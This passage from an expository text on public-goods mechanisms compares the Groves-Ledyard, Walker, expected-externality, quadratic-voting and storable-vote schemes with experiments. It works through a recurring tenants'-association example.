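$$p_i = \frac{q}{n} + x_{i+1} - x_{i+2}$$

where $x_{i+1}$ and $x_{i+2}$ are the messages of the next two members around the circle. With three or more members, she cannot affect her own price. The differences cancel around the circle, so the prices sum to $q$ and the budget balances. She chooses her message so that her marginal value equals her price, and adding these conditions again gives the efficient amount. She could also cancel the purchase and pay nothing, by naming the negative of the others' total. In equilibrium she must therefore be at least as well off as that. Hurwicz's mechanism is similar but asks each member for both a quantity and a price.

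Walker's rule has no penalty to hold members back, so the equilibrium is hard to reach. If the five members of Example B used it and each responded to the previous round, each would try to correct the whole error alone. A rate that was 1 too high would be 4 too low in the next round and 16 too high in the one after.

### Experiments on the penalty and on convergence

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested whether the size of the penalty affects how people play. Earlier experiments had simplified the mechanism or changed the penalty and group size together, and had paid subjects only if they agreed unanimously. Chen and Plott kept groups at five and compared $\gamma = 1$ with $\gamma = 100$. Four groups of California Institute of Technology students played 25 paid rounds under each penalty, two starting with the low one and two with the high one. The students chose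 whole numbers from −2 to 6 and had tables showing what they would earn.

The subjects' preferences differed widely, and one of them lost money on every unit the group bought. The efficient amount was 5 units.

| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount bought | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Messages equal to the equilibrium message | 38% | 80% |
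| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

With the low penalty, 10 of the 20 subjects chose the equilibrium message more often than any other, and with the high penalty all 20 did. Most subjects seemed to respond to what the others had done in earlier rounds. With the high penalty, 81% of messages were best replies to the others' average over all earlier rounds, compared with 52% with the low penalty.

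The efficiency figures understate the difference because they are shares of the highest possible group earnings, which by Chen and Plott's definition include the fixed sums that each subject received. A group that bought nothing would have scored about 51%. As shares of the possible gain over buying nothing, the averages are roughly 82% and 95%.

Those fixed sums were there because the mechanism can leave people worse off. In the low-penalty equilibrium, the subject who disliked the good would lose 5 from the purchase and pay 6.7 towards it.

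The 80% also needs some caution because subjects could reach the high-penalty equilibrium by copying one another. All five equilibrium messages were 1, whereas under the low penalty they were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each subject had to find a different number. Copying could also lead to an inefficient outcome, because the high penalty created other equilibria when messages had to be whole numbers. If all five subjects named 2, the group would buy 10 units, twice the efficient amount. A subject who dropped to 1 would then pay a penalty of 40 and gain at most about 15 from the smaller purchase.

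The subjects mostly avoided such outcomes, but Chen and Plott warn that a still higher penalty would make them more likely. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, everyone names the mean of the others' last messages, and the group settles near where it started. Chen and Plott leave open which penalty is best. This is a practical difficulty for the tenants, because the right value depends on how sharply their preferences curve, which is part of what the delegate is trying to learn.

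Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, added Walker's mechanism to the comparison and let subjects play much longer, for 100 rounds. They ran seven independent sessions of each version. The Groves–Ledyard rule with the high penalty was the most efficient and stable, followed by the same rule with the low penalty and then Walker's mechanism, despite the latter's better theoretical properties.

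Healy found the same weakness in his comparison of five mechanisms. The Groves–Ledyard rule settled close to its equilibrium, while Walker's did not settle and often left subjects with less than they had started with. Walker's rule protects every member from such losses in equilibrium, but the subjects never reached it.

Healy's explanation is that people respond to the average of what others did in the last few rounds. He proves that this behaviour leads to equilibrium if the game has only one equilibrium and is *supermodular*, which here means that each member wants to raise her message when the others raise theirs. The Groves–Ledyard rule has this property when its penalty is high enough. Healy reports that in earlier public-goods experiments on mechanisms with Nash equilibria, play converged only in games known to be supermodular.

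Even so, the Groves–Ledyard rule did worse than the VCG mechanism in Healy's experiment. A mechanism that balances its budget exactly in theory can lose more through bad decisions before participants reach equilibrium than Clarke's rule loses in payments. The tenants may negotiate with their landlord only once a year, so they would not have 25 paid rounds to learn.

### Paying for the expected effect on others

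The Groves–Ledyard rule also works only for decisions that can vary gradually, so members cannot use it to decide whether to accept the package in Example A. The mechanism of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet works for any kind of decision, and members report their values directly.

A Groves scheme keeps a member honest by making her care about the others' reported values. The *expected-externality mechanism* uses an average instead. Before anyone reports, the delegate and the members share beliefs about how likely each set of values is. When member $i$ reports $r_i$, the delegate calculates how much the efficient decision would be worth to the others on average, given that report:

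$$\xi_i(r_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} v_j\big(d^*(r_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

It credits her with this amount, and the other members pay for it in equal shares. Her net payment is

$$t_i = -\,\xi_i(r_i) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \xi_j(r_j)$$

Member $j$ is credited $\xi_j$, and each of the other $n-1$ members is charged $\xi_j/(n-1)$, so the payments always sum to zero. The delegate can fund the credits this way because $\xi_j$ depends only on member $j$'s report. In a Groves scheme, what a member receives depends on everyone's report, so the terms don't separate by member.

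Her report affects only her own credit and the decision. If the others are honest, she expects to gain the total of everyone's values, including her own, minus an amount she can't influence. The efficient decision maximises that total whatever the others' values are, and she gets that decision only if she tells the truth, so honesty is her best choice on average.

We return to the eight cases used earlier to show that the budget in Example A cannot balance. Ana's value is 50 or 35, Ben's is −30 or 0, and Chloe's is −10 or 0. We assume that each tenant's two values are equally likely and that the tenants' values are independent. The efficient choice is to accept unless the values are 35, −30 and −10.

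If Ben reports 0, the delegate always accepts, and the deal is worth 37.5 to Ana and Chloe on average. If he reports −30, the delegate rejects the deal in one case out of four, and the average falls to 31.25, so claiming a loss reduces Ben's credit by 6.25. If he really stands to lose 30, a one-in-four chance of stopping the deal is worth 7.5 to him, so he is better off reporting the loss. If he has nothing to lose, he reports 0, because claiming a loss would reduce his credit and gain him nothing.

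With the values of Example A, the payments are as follows.

| | Value of acceptance | Credit $\xi_i$ | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | −20 | 48.75 | 1.25 |
| Ben | −30 | 31.25 | −28.125 | −1.875 |
| Chloe | −10 | 26.25 | −20.625 | 10.625 |
| Total | +10 | | 0 | 10 |

The tenants keep the full gain of 10, whereas under Clarke's rule they would have lost a combined 30. They can also divide the gain differently, without affecting anyone's incentives, by agreeing in advance on fixed payments that sum to zero.

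### Dependence on shared beliefs

All this depends on the odds being right. Suppose Ben finds out that Ana's value is 50. He knows that the delegate will accept whatever he says, so he can claim that the deal costs him nothing and collect an extra 6.25. Even if he isn't certain, lying is his better choice if he thinks there is more than a 58% chance that Ana's value is 50, compared with the 50% that the delegate assumes. If Ana's value turns out to be 35 and Chloe's −10, his lie makes the delegate accept a deal that costs the group 5.

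This mechanism works only if every member accepts the delegate's odds and expects the others to be honest, whereas Clarke's rule doesn't need shared beliefs. Neighbours who talk to one another about the landlord's offer are unlikely to meet these conditions. The delegate also can't safely ask them for the odds, because their answers would affect the payments.

The simple formula also assumes that members' values are independent. If Ben's dislike of the package makes it more likely that Chloe dislikes it too, his own value changes what he expects from the others, and the delegate's average is wrong for him. Later work relaxed this assumption. Odahara cites a 2004 paper by d'Aspremont and co-authors that identifies a condition on the members' information under which a designer can always balance a Bayesian mechanism's budget without changing its decisions.

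### When members may refuse to take part

The formulas so far assume that members must participate. Suppose instead that any tenant can stop the deal by walking away once she knows her own value, and that everyone then gets 0. Under the payments above, Ana would walk away. If her value is 50, she loses 0.6 on average over Ben's and Chloe's possible values, and if it is 35, she loses 14.4 on average.

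In this small example, the delegate can design other payments that keep everybody willing to take part, because each tenant has only two possible values and the incentives leave some slack. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this slack disappears when values vary continuously. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, and whose possible values overlap, so that trade is sometimes efficient and sometimes not. In that setting, no mechanism can be efficient, be Bayesian incentive compatible, need no outside subsidy and ensure that both always want to take part.

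The same reasoning applies to two tenants. Suppose Ana's gain from a deal and Ben's loss can each be anything from 0 to 60, with all combinations equally likely. The deal should go ahead when her gain exceeds his loss. The delegate can achieve this by charging Ana whatever loss Ben reports and paying Ben whatever gain Ana reports. Neither can affect their own price, so both report honestly, and neither ever regrets taking part. But if Ana's gain is 50 and Ben's loss is 30, the delegate collects 30 and pays out 50. The shortfall always equals the net gain from the deal, which averages 10 over all the cases.

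No efficient mechanism has a smaller shortfall. With continuous values, if two Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms make the same decisions, a member's expected results under them differ only by a fixed amount, whatever the member's value. The delegate could therefore reduce its shortfall only by charging Ana or Ben a fixed fee. But Ana already expects exactly 0 if she gains nothing from the deal, as does Ben if he would lose 60, and either would then leave if charged.

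So the two tenants would need an outsider to contribute as much as their deals are worth on average. Without that contribution, either one of them must be forced to take part, or some deals that would benefit them jointly must fail because Ana understates her gain or Ben overstates his loss to get better terms.

Members can avoid the problem by committing before they know their own values. In the example with three tenants, the average gain over all eight cases is about 23, and fixed payments can give each tenant an expected 7.7. All three would sign up on those terms, but the commitment has to hold afterwards. Once Ben learns that the deal would cost him 30, he expects to end up 6.7 worse off than under rejection, and he would leave if the association's rules let him.

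## Quadratic voting with money

The expected-externality mechanism can settle a yes-or-no decision without losing money, but the delegate must know in advance how likely each set of values is. With *quadratic voting*, the delegate does not need to know this. Members buy votes, or fractions of votes, for or against a proposal, and each pays the square of the number she buys, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and five cost 25. The delegate accepts the proposal if the votes for it outnumber the votes against.

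### How the idea developed

The penalty in the Groves–Ledyard rule already rose with the square of a member's distance from the others. According to Lalley and Weyl, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser were the first to argue, in 1980, that the price of influence has to be quadratic. They considered groups that decide several issues at once, where each outcome can vary gradually and members have no money to transfer. The group was meant to reach its decision over repeated rounds.

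Glen Weyl independently arrived at the same reasoning. In 2012 he proposed selling votes at a quadratic price for choices between two options, and conjectured that the decisions would become efficient as groups grew. Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Electoral Design*, reached almost the same rule in a different way. Steven Lalley, a statistician, later worked with Weyl on the proofs.

### Why the price is the square

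Suppose acceptance is worth $u$ to a member, and she believes that each extra vote she buys raises the chance of acceptance by $p$. An extra vote is then worth $pu$ to her. If $v$ votes cost $v^2$, the cost of buying slightly more rises at the rate $2v$. She stops buying when the two are equal:

$$2v = pu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{p}{2}\,u$$

A member who opposes the deal has a negative $u$ and buys votes against it. If all members hold the same belief about $p$, each member's votes are the same multiple of her value. The votes then add up to a positive number exactly when the values do, so the decision is efficient.

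Economists call this assumption *price-taking*, because members treat $p$ as fixed. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, trace its use in voting to Dennis Mueller in 1973 and Charles Laine in 1977. They then consider other pricing rules. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, members buy votes in proportion to $|u|^{1/(a-1)}$. The table applies this to Example A, where Ben and Chloe lose 30 and 10. Accepting is efficient if Ana gains 50 but not if she gains 35.

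| Price of $v$ votes | Votes are proportional to | Decision if Ana gains 50 | Decision if Ana gains 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^{1.5}$ | The square of the value | Accept | Accept (inefficient) |
| $v^2$ | The value | Accept | Reject |
| $v^3$ | The square root of the value | Reject (inefficient) | Reject |

With an exponent close to 1, the member with the strongest feelings outvotes all the others combined. With a very high exponent, everybody buys about one vote, which amounts to majority voting.

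Other price schedules fail too, including those that are not simple powers. Suppose two members lose $x$ and $y$ from a deal and a third gains $x + y$. She should win if she gained slightly more and lose if she gained slightly less, so at $x + y$ she must buy exactly as many votes as the other two together. This can hold for all $x$ and $y$ only if votes are proportional to value. Members buy votes until the marginal cost equals $pu$, so the marginal cost must be proportional to the number of votes, which is true only of a quadratic price.

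### Example A with votes for sale

Suppose each tenant believes that one more vote changes the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. Half of 0.2 is 0.1, so she buys a tenth of a vote for each unit of value. The delegate divides each payment equally between the other two tenants.

| Member | Value of acceptance | Votes | Payment | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | 5 for | 25 | 5 | +30 |
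| Ben | −30 | 3 against | 9 | 13 | −26 |
| Chloe | −10 | 1 against | 1 | 17 | +6 |
| Total | +10 | 1 for | 35 | 35 | +10 |

The deal goes through by one vote, and the tenants keep the full gain of 10. A member's refund comes only from what the others paid, so it doesn't change how many votes she wants to buy. The refund isn't compensation for a member's losses, though. Ben's spending goes to the other two, so Chloe receives more than he does even though she loses less from the deal.

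The refund is harmless only in a single vote in which everyone buys at the same time. Suppose the tenants could see each other's purchases and then buy more votes. Chloe might buy a second vote early on, which would cost her 3 more. If Ana responded by buying a sixth vote, her payment would rise by 11, and Chloe would receive half of that, 5.5, leaving her 2.5 better off.

The rule also assumes that voters treat the odds as beyond their influence, which is implausible with only three voters. If each vote moved the chance of acceptance by 20 points, Ana's five votes would take the deal from certain rejection to certain acceptance. And if Ben knew that the others would buy 5 and 1 votes, he would buy slightly more than 4, paying about 16 instead of 9 to avoid a loss of 30.

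No set of purchases is stable when the tenants know one another's values. Tenants who expect to lose would rather buy no votes. The winning side then needs hardly any, but if it buys so few, the losers can cheaply overturn the result. Quadratic voting therefore depends on voters being unsure how the vote will go.

### The link to Clarke's rule

Goeree and Zhang started with what the expected-externality mechanism charges in a large group whose members are equally likely to favour either outcome, rather than with the price of a vote.

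Consider a member who gains $u$ from acceptance. She is pivotal only if the others' total is against her by some amount $s$ smaller than $u$, and the change then costs them $s$. In a large group, all totals close to zero are about equally likely, with some density $f$. The average cost of her report to the others is therefore

$$\int_0^u s\,f\,ds = \frac{f u^2}{2}$$

A member who cares twice as much changes the decision twice as often, at twice the average cost each time, so her influence costs the others four times as much. Clarke's rule would also charge her the square on average. Under Clarke's rule, most members of a large group pay nothing and a few pay a great deal, whereas under quadratic voting everyone who cares pays a little. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, see one principle behind all the mechanisms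 from Vickrey onwards: a process is efficient if all participants bear the marginal costs of their actions.

The density depends on the size of the group and how much values vary. With 101 members and a standard deviation of 40, a member who gains 50 should pay about 1.25. In *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016), the delegate uses these figures to set the price, so that members in a large group buy about as many votes as the decision is worth to them. In Weyl's version the price is always $v^2$, so the delegate needs no figures, and members adjust the number of votes they buy. Their votes then show how strongly they feel relative to one another, but not what the deal is worth to anyone in money.

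### Buying movements of the exchange rate

Suppose the five members of Example B, whose ideal rates are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8, have intensity weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. The efficient rate is the weighted mean, $39/8 = 4.875$, where the total weighted loss is about 81. The loss would be 109 at the plain mean of 3 and 147 at the median of 2.

In the spirit of Hylland and Zeckhauser, the delegate can announce a provisional rate and let members buy movements up or down. A movement of $x$ costs $12.5x^2$, and the group fixes the coefficient 12.5 in advance. The delegate adds up the purchases, announces the new rate, and repeats this until the rate stops moving, then charges members only for the last round.

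At a rate $r$, a small increase is worth $2w_i(a_i - r)$ per unit to a member with ideal $a_i$ and weight $w_i$. The marginal cost of a movement is $25x_i$, so she buys

$$x_i = \frac{w_i\,(a_i - r)}{12.5}$$

At a provisional rate of 3, the members buy changes of −0.16, −0.16, −0.08, 0 and 1.6, which raise the rate to 4.2. In the next round it rises to about 4.63. The rate stops changing when the purchases sum to zero, so that $\sum_i w_i(a_i - r) = 0$. Only the weighted mean satisfies this condition.

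| Member's ideal rate | Weight | Movement bought at 4.875 | Payment | Net payment after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 1.20 | −2.46 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 1.20 | −2.46 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.23 | 0.66 | −3.13 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.28 | −3.61 |
| 8 | 4 | +1.00 | 12.50 | 11.66 |
| Total | | 0 | 15.85 | 0 |

Here each member gets back a quarter of what the other four pay. The purchases equal the amounts by which the members' messages would differ from the mean under the Groves–Ledyard rule with $\gamma = 25$, so the two schemes are closely related. Both can also overshoot by more each round, which would happen here if the group had set the price below 4 instead of 12.5.

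The calculation assumes that members respond to the current rate without looking ahead. Early purchases cost nothing, so a member could use them to mislead the others. She could also push the rate away from the level the others want, to collect a share of what they spend pushing it back. Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that their procedure would reach the optimum when preferences are private, but Lalley and Weyl point out that their own theorems have no direct implications for it.

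### What Lalley and Weyl proved

For choices between two options, Lalley and Weyl replaced the assumption of a common $p$ with a full account of what members know. Each of $N$ members has a private value $u$, and gains $u$ under one outcome and $-u$ under the other. The values are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows, which has a smallest and a largest possible value and includes values near both. The outcome is also *smoothed*, so when the vote total is close to zero, the result is a compromise that shifts gradually from one option to the other.

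They studied Bayesian equilibria in which members with the same value buy the same number of votes, and proved that at least one always exists. In such an equilibrium, members do not all face exactly the same $p$, contrary to what the simple derivation assumes. But the assumption is nearly true for almost everybody in a large group, and the inefficiency shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. How it shrinks depends on whether the average of the possible values is zero.

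**An average of zero.** Neither outcome is the favourite before members learn their values. In a large group of $N$ members, everyone buys votes almost exactly in proportion to her value, at $\beta$ votes per unit of value. The vote total then typically lies within a distance proportional to $\beta\sqrt{N}$ from zero, so the chance of a close result is proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt{N})$. Members buy votes in proportion to that chance, so $\beta$ is proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt{N})$, and hence to $N^{-1/4}$. In a group sixteen times as large, a member with the same value buys half as many votes.

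When the average value is above zero, the proposal is much more likely to be accepted than rejected, and almost everyone buys votes in proportion to her value divided by $N$. The vote total therefore stays near a fixed positive number however large the group is.

If nobody expected a close result, members would have no reason to buy votes, the vote total would shrink, and one determined opponent could buy the decision. If the total were very high, no opponent would try, a close result would be almost impossible, and members would again stop buying votes. The total settles at the level where even the most intense opponent is only just tempted to overturn the decision.

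If the outcome switches almost abruptly from one option to the other, and the most intense possible opponent would lose 50 from acceptance, the total is about $\sqrt{50}$, or 7 votes, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. An opponent whose loss is extremely close to 50 buys slightly more than 7 votes and pays about 50 for them. Lalley and Weyl call such members *extremists* and prove that they must exist in equilibrium if the range over which the outcome shifts is narrow enough. But the chance that a given group contains an extremist falls in proportion to $1/N$, and the wrong side wins almost only in groups that contain one.

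The theorems concern smoothed outcomes, so they do not strictly cover an association that must either accept or reject a package. They also require independent values, as the simple expected-externality formula does.

*Quadratic Voting* describes the welfare loss as generally falling in proportion to $1/N$. The technical paper supports this rate for votes with a favourite, where the chance of an extremist falls at the same rate. When the average value is zero, the paper proves only that the loss approaches zero as $N$ grows. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that the loss in this case is about $\mu_3^2/(16\sigma^6 N)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values and $\mu_3$ is the average of their cubes. On a scale where 100% means always choosing wrongly, the conjectured loss for a group of 100 with a fairly lopsided distribution (a skewness of 2) is about 0.25%. They also conjecture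 that large groups have essentially only one equilibrium.

### How much money changes hands

The theorems also determine how payments change with the number of members, $N$. When the average value is zero, each member buys votes in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$ and so pays in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, and the total grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. When there is a favourite, each ordinary member pays in proportion to $N^{-2}$, and their total falls in proportion to $1/N$. An extremist pays a large fixed sum but appears with probability proportional to $1/N$, so the expected total still falls at that rate.

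Total payments grow with $\sqrt{N}$, and in a balanced vote so does the benefit of choosing well. Goeree and Zhang's formulas imply that, in a large group, the payments equal half of what members gain from an efficient decision compared with a coin toss. If values follow a normal distribution, majority voting secures about 80% of that gain without any payments. A group that destroyed the money would then be better off with a majority vote, so quadratic voting needs the refund as much as Clarke's rule needs a rebate.

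Goeree and Zhang find that, with the refund, members of a large, evenly balanced group can expect to do better than under majority voting by an amount proportional to $(|u| - \sigma)^2$. Members who care very little gain because they receive a share of the others' payments, and members who care a great deal gain because they win more often. Only a member whose intensity $|u|$ exactly equals the standard deviation $\sigma$ is indifferent. These gains are averages before the vote, so someone in Ben's position can still lose.

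### When members misjudge their influence

Quadratic voting is not strategyproof, because the right number of votes depends on $p$, which members have to guess. In Example A, suppose Ana believes that a vote changes the chance by 20 percentage points, while Ben and Chloe believe it changes the chance by 30. Ben then buys 4.5 votes and Chloe buys 1.5, and their 6 votes defeat Ana's 5. The delegate makes the wrong decision whenever Ben and Chloe's estimate is more than 1.25 times Ana's.

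Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, examines how much such errors matter. His answers rest on approximations. He calls a result a "claim" if he is at least 90% confident that he could prove it, and a "conjecture" if his confidence is closer to 75%. He measures inefficiency on a scale from 0%, for a group that always decides correctly, to 100%, for one that always decides wrongly.

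Errors that have nothing to do with a member's value partly cancel out in a large group. Suppose each member's estimate of $p$ is the true figure multiplied by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. If the average value is zero, Weyl claims that inefficiency approaches

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

With normally distributed values, majority voting has an inefficiency of about 10%. By Weyl's formula, quadratic voting reaches that level only when $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is about 0.76, meaning that members commonly misjudge their influence by three-quarters. Weyl notes that rare but huge errors could do more harm, because a few members would then cast most of the votes.

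Errors that depend on which side a voter is on don't cancel. If nobody knows how popular the deal is, each tenant can treat her own opinion as evidence of what the others think. When most people expect the deal to win, a tenant who dislikes it therefore expects a closer vote than a supporter does, and she buys more votes for each unit of value. This favours the side that people expect to lose. The bias limits itself, because that side's supporters would have no reason to buy extra votes if they became the likely winners.

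Weyl has no general result for this case, but the inefficiency never exceeds 5% in his examples. He estimates 4% for an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, compared with 47% for majority voting. Majority voting does better in some of his other examples. If values are spread symmetrically around an uncertain average, the majority is always right in a large group, while quadratic voting can have an inefficiency of 2.2%.

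Some mistakes may make quadratic voting more efficient. If members overestimate their small chance of changing the result, or enjoy voting for their side, they buy more votes even when there is a clear favourite, so an extremist has to pay more to overturn the outcome. Weyl claims that inefficiency may then vanish faster than if members were perfectly rational.

### Small groups and more than two options

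A tenants' association with a dozen members can't rely much on theorems about large groups. Goeree and Zhang show that the decision is fully efficient with two voters whose values come from the same symmetric distribution. The voters don't buy votes in exact proportion to their values, but the one who cares more always buys more, which is enough for efficiency when there are only two. For other small groups, *Quadratic Voting* reports numerical calculations of equilibria by Bharat Chandar and Weyl, in which quadratic voting rarely loses more than a few percentage points of efficiency, whereas majority voting can lose nearly all of it.

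These calculations assume that members know the distribution of values and use it to work out their best purchases. The tenants in Example A go wrong because they either know too much, and can predict one another's votes, or know too little, and hold beliefs about $p$ that cannot all be right.

With three or more options, the argument for the square is incomplete. Suppose the landlord also offers the smaller package, and the delegate sells votes for each of the three outcomes separately. Ana likes the full offer best, but she may expect the real choice to be between the smaller package and rejection. She would then spend her money on those two, because votes for the full offer would probably change nothing. Her purchases would reflect her guess about which outcomes could win as well as how much she values them. Lalley and Weyl's theorems cover only choices between two options, so they do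 not settle whether the resulting decisions would be efficient.

### An experiment in Zurich

Goeree and Zhang tested their version on 250 students in Zurich, in groups of 3 and 11. In each round, subjects were randomly assigned to favour one of two options. A subject's stake was 10 with a probability of three-quarters and 70 otherwise, and she gained or lost that amount depending on the result. Subjects could buy up to 10 votes, in whole numbers, and received an equal share of what each of the others paid. They first played 20 rounds under both quadratic and majority voting. Each group then decided by majority vote which of the two to use for 20 more rounds.

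Efficiency in the table runs from −100%, if the group always picks the less valuable option, to 100%. The figures for majority voting assume that nobody votes by mistake. Both columns of percentages cover only the groups that chose quadratic voting.

| Group size | Price of $b$ votes | Majority voting | Quadratic voting | Groups choosing quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2b^2/3$ | 78.6% | 93.0% | 4 of 10 |
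| 11 | $b^2/3$ | 71.0% | 84.8% | 9 of 10 |
| 11 | $2b^2/3$ | 71.2% | 89.1% | 9 of 10 |

Quadratic voting did better in every setting, although subjects didn't buy votes as the theory predicts. In groups of three, the theory predicts that subjects with low stakes will buy 1 vote and those with high stakes 5. On average they bought 1.61 and 4.39, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. With 11 members and the lower price, the prediction for subjects with low stakes is still 1 vote, but they bought more than in the other two settings. They seem to have thought more about what they were willing to spend than about their chance of changing the result. Goeree and Zhang can explain much of the pattern by assuming that subjects overestimated that chance and made random errors.

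The decisions were good because even a ratio of 3 to 1 reveals a lot about intensity. Rounds were difficult when most members favoured the less valuable option. Majority voting always fails in such rounds, with an efficiency of −100%. Quadratic voting reached 55% at the higher price and 43% at the lower one.

In the experiment, subjects with low stakes did better than under majority voting in all three settings. Those with high stakes did better only in groups of three. In groups of 11, they did about as well at the lower price and worse at the higher one, because their payments went to the others. These results run counter to the objection, sometimes raised, that selling votes benefits those who care most at the expense of everyone else.

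However, the design avoided the hardest cases. Both options were equally likely to be the better one, so the experiment didn't test votes with a clear favourite, where the theory predicts extremists. The limit of 10 votes ruled out very large purchases, and the subjects had 20 rounds of practice with a known distribution of stakes.

### Votes on a question of fact

Members sometimes want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. For example, all the tenants may want whichever package leads to faster repairs, but only Ben knows that the repair firm is about to close.

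Weyl expected quadratic voting to do well here too, because a member with strong evidence can buy more votes than one with a hunch. He gave an example in which it gathers information that majority voting misses, but he also worried that because members pay for their own votes, each may leave it to the others to act on what they know.

In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (*Management Science*, 2025), Benhaim, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that quadratic voting is no longer optimal when members hold private information about a common question. It can even do worse than a linear rule, under which the cost of voting power rises in proportion to the amount bought. The rising price of each additional vote discourages the best-informed members from buying as many votes as their information deserves. If Ben's information deserves ten times the weight of a neighbour's guess, he has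 to pay a hundred times as much to give it that weight, while all the tenants share the benefit.

The best rule depends on how stakes and information are spread among the members. Before choosing a price for their votes, a delegate would therefore have to know whether its members disagree about what they want or about the facts, and it cannot learn this from the votes.

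## Credits instead of money

A delegate that sells votes learns how much members are willing to pay, which depends on their wealth as well as on how strongly they feel. Suppose Ana is much richer than her neighbours, so a unit of money matters half as much to her as to them. In Example A she would still pay up to 50 for a deal that costs Ben and Chloe 40 between them, so accepting it is efficient. But measured in units that matter equally to all three, she gains only 25 while they lose 40.

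### The case against selling votes

Ben Laurence and Itai Sher developed this objection to quadratic voting in 2017. Let $u_i$ be the effect of a decision on member $i$'s welfare, and $b_i$ the welfare she gets from one more unit of money. She is willing to pay up to $u_i/b_i$, and she buys votes in proportion to that ratio. Maximising total welfare would require votes proportional to $u_i$ alone.

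The difference does no harm if rich and poor members have the same mix of views. Both groups' votes then favour the same side, and quadratic voting selects the decision with the highest total welfare, which majority voting may miss. The difference can do harm when views vary with wealth. Suppose an association has 20 rich and 80 poor tenants, and a unit of money matters four times as much to the poor as to the rich. A proposal would reduce each rich tenant's welfare by one unit and increase each poor tenant's welfare by the amount in the first column.

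| Gain to each poor tenant | Better for total welfare | Majority voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Between 0.25 and 1 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Above 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

So either rule can be better. Laurence and Sher argue that a voting rule should be judged by the payments that will actually accompany its decisions. This is their answer to economists who might object that the winners under quadratic voting could always compensate the losers, as Ana could in Example A. When Ana bought five votes in the earlier example, she ended up with +30, Ben with −26 and Chloe with +6 after refunds. If Ana's money counts half as much as the others', the total is −5, and the three would have been better off as a group rejecting the deal.

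Their second argument is that legitimacy requires giving members an equal opportunity to influence important decisions, whatever the result. If everyone were equally wealthy, Ben could not complain that Ana had bought more votes, because he could have bought as many at the same sacrifice. When wealth is unequal, he can complain, and as the gap widens, the poorest members come close to having no vote. Majority voting can also leave a minority permanently outvoted, but it does not give the rich a standing advantage.

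Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who proposed quadratic voting for political decisions in 2015, reply that wealthy people already buy influence through lobbying and campaign donations, and that a market in votes might replace some of that. They also argue that majority voting restricts freedom by stopping people from expressing how much an issue matters to them. They add that a government could combine quadratic voting with redistribution, or charge richer voters more.

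The first reply depends on how lobbyists would respond, which nobody knows, and it matters little for a tenants' association. The last reply is more promising. For example, one vote could cost 0.1% of a member's wealth and two votes 0.4%. If the benefit of an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to wealth, these prices exactly cancel the advantage of the rich. Laurence and Sher accept the calculation but note that how much money matters to people at different levels of wealth is largely a value judgment. They would rather not write that judgment into a basic voting rule, and they expect many people to find any wealth test for voting offensive.

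Posner and Weyl concede that their arguments do not persuade most people, and vote buying is taboo in many communities. But they and their critics nearly agree on giving every member the same amount of an artificial currency instead.

### How an allowance replaces a price

If Ana has a fixed allowance of credits for several decisions, any credit she spends on one is unavailable for the others, so she cannot exaggerate her preferences on all of them. Credits are worthless after the vote, so there is no surplus to dispose of.

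Suppose Ana and Ben vote on two proposals, a new lift and longer opening hours for the courtyard. Rejection is worth 0 to both.

| | Lift | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | +2 | −1 |
| Ben's value | −1 | +2 |

Under majority voting, both proposals end in a tie. If a coin toss settles each one, Ana and Ben can each expect to gain 0.5. Under a different rule, each of them marks one proposal as important, and a marked vote beats an unmarked one. If both are honest, both proposals pass and each of them gains 1. If Ana marks the courtyard instead, both proposals are tied again, and her expected gain falls to 0.5.

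A member can sometimes gain by marking dishonestly, however. Suppose Ben would gain 1 from the lift, and Ana knows it. The lift will pass without her mark, so she does better by marking the courtyard, where she can force a coin toss. Her expected gain rises from 1 to 1.5, while the total for both falls from 4 to 3.5. An allowance therefore works best when members cannot predict where the others will agree with them.

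### Storable votes

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed a voting scheme for committees that meet regularly, with the European Union in mind. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can either cast it or save it for later, but cannot borrow votes from future meetings.

Suppose there are two members and two meetings. At each meeting, a member's value for the proposal is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and she learns it only when the meeting begins. Coin tosses settle ties. Casting her vote at the first meeting raises her chance of getting her way there by a quarter, whatever the other member does, and saving it raises her chance at the second meeting by the same amount. So she should cast it at the first meeting if her intensity is above 0.5, the average she expects at the second.

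Casella's formulas imply that each member can then expect a total gain of 0.281 over the two meetings, compared with 0.25 under ordinary voting. Efficient decisions at both meetings would give 0.333, so storable votes achieve three-eighths of the possible improvement over ordinary voting. If the second meeting matters as much as the first, a member gains from the scheme with any threshold between 0 and 1, whatever threshold the other member uses.

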